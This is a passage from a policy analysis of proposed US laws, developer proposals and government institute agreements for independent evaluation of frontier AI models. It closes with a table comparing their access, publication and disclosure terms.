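Two proposals would make outside checks mandatory across the US, but neither is law. The Great American AI Act, a bipartisan discussion draft from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, would create "independent verification organizations". According to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), the director of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing body, would license and oversee them.

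Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* reports that large developers would have to hire one of these organizations every six months and give it full access to records, staff and systems. Penalties could reach $1 million per violation per day. The organizations would report to CAISI. If one found a product too dangerous to release, a state or federal attorney general could ask a court to block it, according to the Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, an opinion piece supporting the bill.

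A harsh report would therefore have consequences even if the public never read it. Licensing would also make evaluators less dependent on developers' goodwill, since a company would have to hire a licensed evaluator and couldn't limit what that evaluator saw. But the company could still choose which licensed evaluator to hire, and the government could refuse a license to one it disliked.

In June 2026 Anthropic called for a law requiring developers to test their models, publish summaries of the results and engage at least one qualified independent evaluator to review the results (Quartz, 2026). Penalties would depend on a company's worldwide revenue and rise with repeated violations. The evaluator would review the developer's own findings, which is close to what the Frontier Model Forum calls confirmation.

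In October, Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The bill would not require evaluators to have a license, which would make it easier for new organizations to enter the field but also easier for a developer to pick a friendly one. It would also have overridden some state laws, possibly including the Illinois audit requirement. Anthropic said it would rewrite that part because the wording was too imprecise.

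### What government evaluators publish

Government institutes also test models under agreements with developers. The institutes don't need the developers' money, but they need the developers' permission to test unreleased models unless a law compels access.

In February 2024, the UK's AI Security Institute (then called the AI Safety Institute) said it planned to keep the details of its methods confidential and publish only some results, leaving out proprietary, sensitive and national security information. That May, it published results for five models that it identified only by color. All five had weak safeguards, but customers couldn't use the results to choose a safer product because the institute didn't name the companies that had built the models.

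In late 2024, the institute and its US counterpart published more specific results in joint reports on their pre-release tests of an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and of OpenAI's o1. These reports show that government institutes can name a developer they have an agreement with. The agreements are not public, so it is unclear whether either company had a right to stop them.

The US institute announced its first agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024. The announcement covered access to models before and after release and safety feedback to the companies, but it included no commitment to publish results. The institute became CAISI in 2025, and officials have since renegotiated the agreements. Aruba Today's *U.S. to assess new AI models before their release* (May 2026) quotes CAISI's plan to "conduct pre-deployment evaluations and targeted research", which also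 leaves out what happens to the findings.

The government has also kept other parts of its relationship with developers secret. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*, reported in August that the administration had met with the leading companies to clear up confusion about how it regulates frontier models, but was keeping its rules private. Evaluators and academics can't look up what the companies have promised the government.

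CAISI has been much blunter about models it can download. In September 2025 it published a long report criticizing the security of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. It needed no agreement to do this. But DeepSeek is a foreign competitor, so the difference may reflect national interest as much as freedom from a contract.

A government evaluator may also have its own reasons to withhold findings. Officials might not want to embarrass a company that supplies the military, or to reveal how well a model can plan a cyberattack. A law could address the concern about embarrassment by requiring the evaluator to publish at least a summary of every completed evaluation within a fixed period, with security details removed.

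### The five terms in each instrument

In the table, "not listed" means the term doesn't appear in the published commitments or in the descriptions of the bills discussed above. The second column shows whether a developer must hire or admit an evaluator, not whether the evaluator may publish.

| Instrument | Duty to hire or admit outsiders | Right to publish | Short review on limited grounds | No loss of access for unfavorable results | Study plan fixed in advance | Disclosure of sponsorship |
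|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice, before release (voluntary) | Yes, with two exemptions | No: only freedom to reach conclusions | No | No | No | Partial: conflict-of-interest policies |
| EU Code of Practice, after release (voluntary) | Yes, unless the model is no riskier than an existing one | Partial: no retaliation for publishing | Partial: 30 business days, with exceptions and no list of grounds | Partial: no legal or technical retaliation | No | Partial: conflict-of-interest policies |
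| EU Digital Services Act, Article 40 (binding) | Yes: data from designated services | Yes: researchers must commit to publishing | Yes: the company has no right to review the paper | Yes: only the regulator can end access | Partial: the regulator approves the planned research | Yes: in the application |
| California SB 53 (binding) | No | No | No | No | No | No |
| Illinois SB 315 (binding; audits from 2028) | Yes: annual audit | Partial: the developer must publish a redacted report | Partial: 30 days and a closed list, but the developer applies it | No | No | Partial: conflicts of interest, but not the fee |
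| White House Accord (voluntary) | Yes: by December 31, 2026 | Not listed | Not listed | Not listed | Not listed | Not listed |
| Great American AI Act (draft) | Yes: every six months | Not listed: reports go to CAISI | Not listed | Not listed | Not listed | Not listed |
| Anthropic's June 2026 proposal | Yes: at least one evaluator | Not listed: the developer publishes summaries | Not listed | Not listed | Not listed | Not listed |
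| Agreements with the UK institute and CAISI (voluntary) | No | Partial: both have published some results | Not listed | Not listed | Not listed | Not listed |
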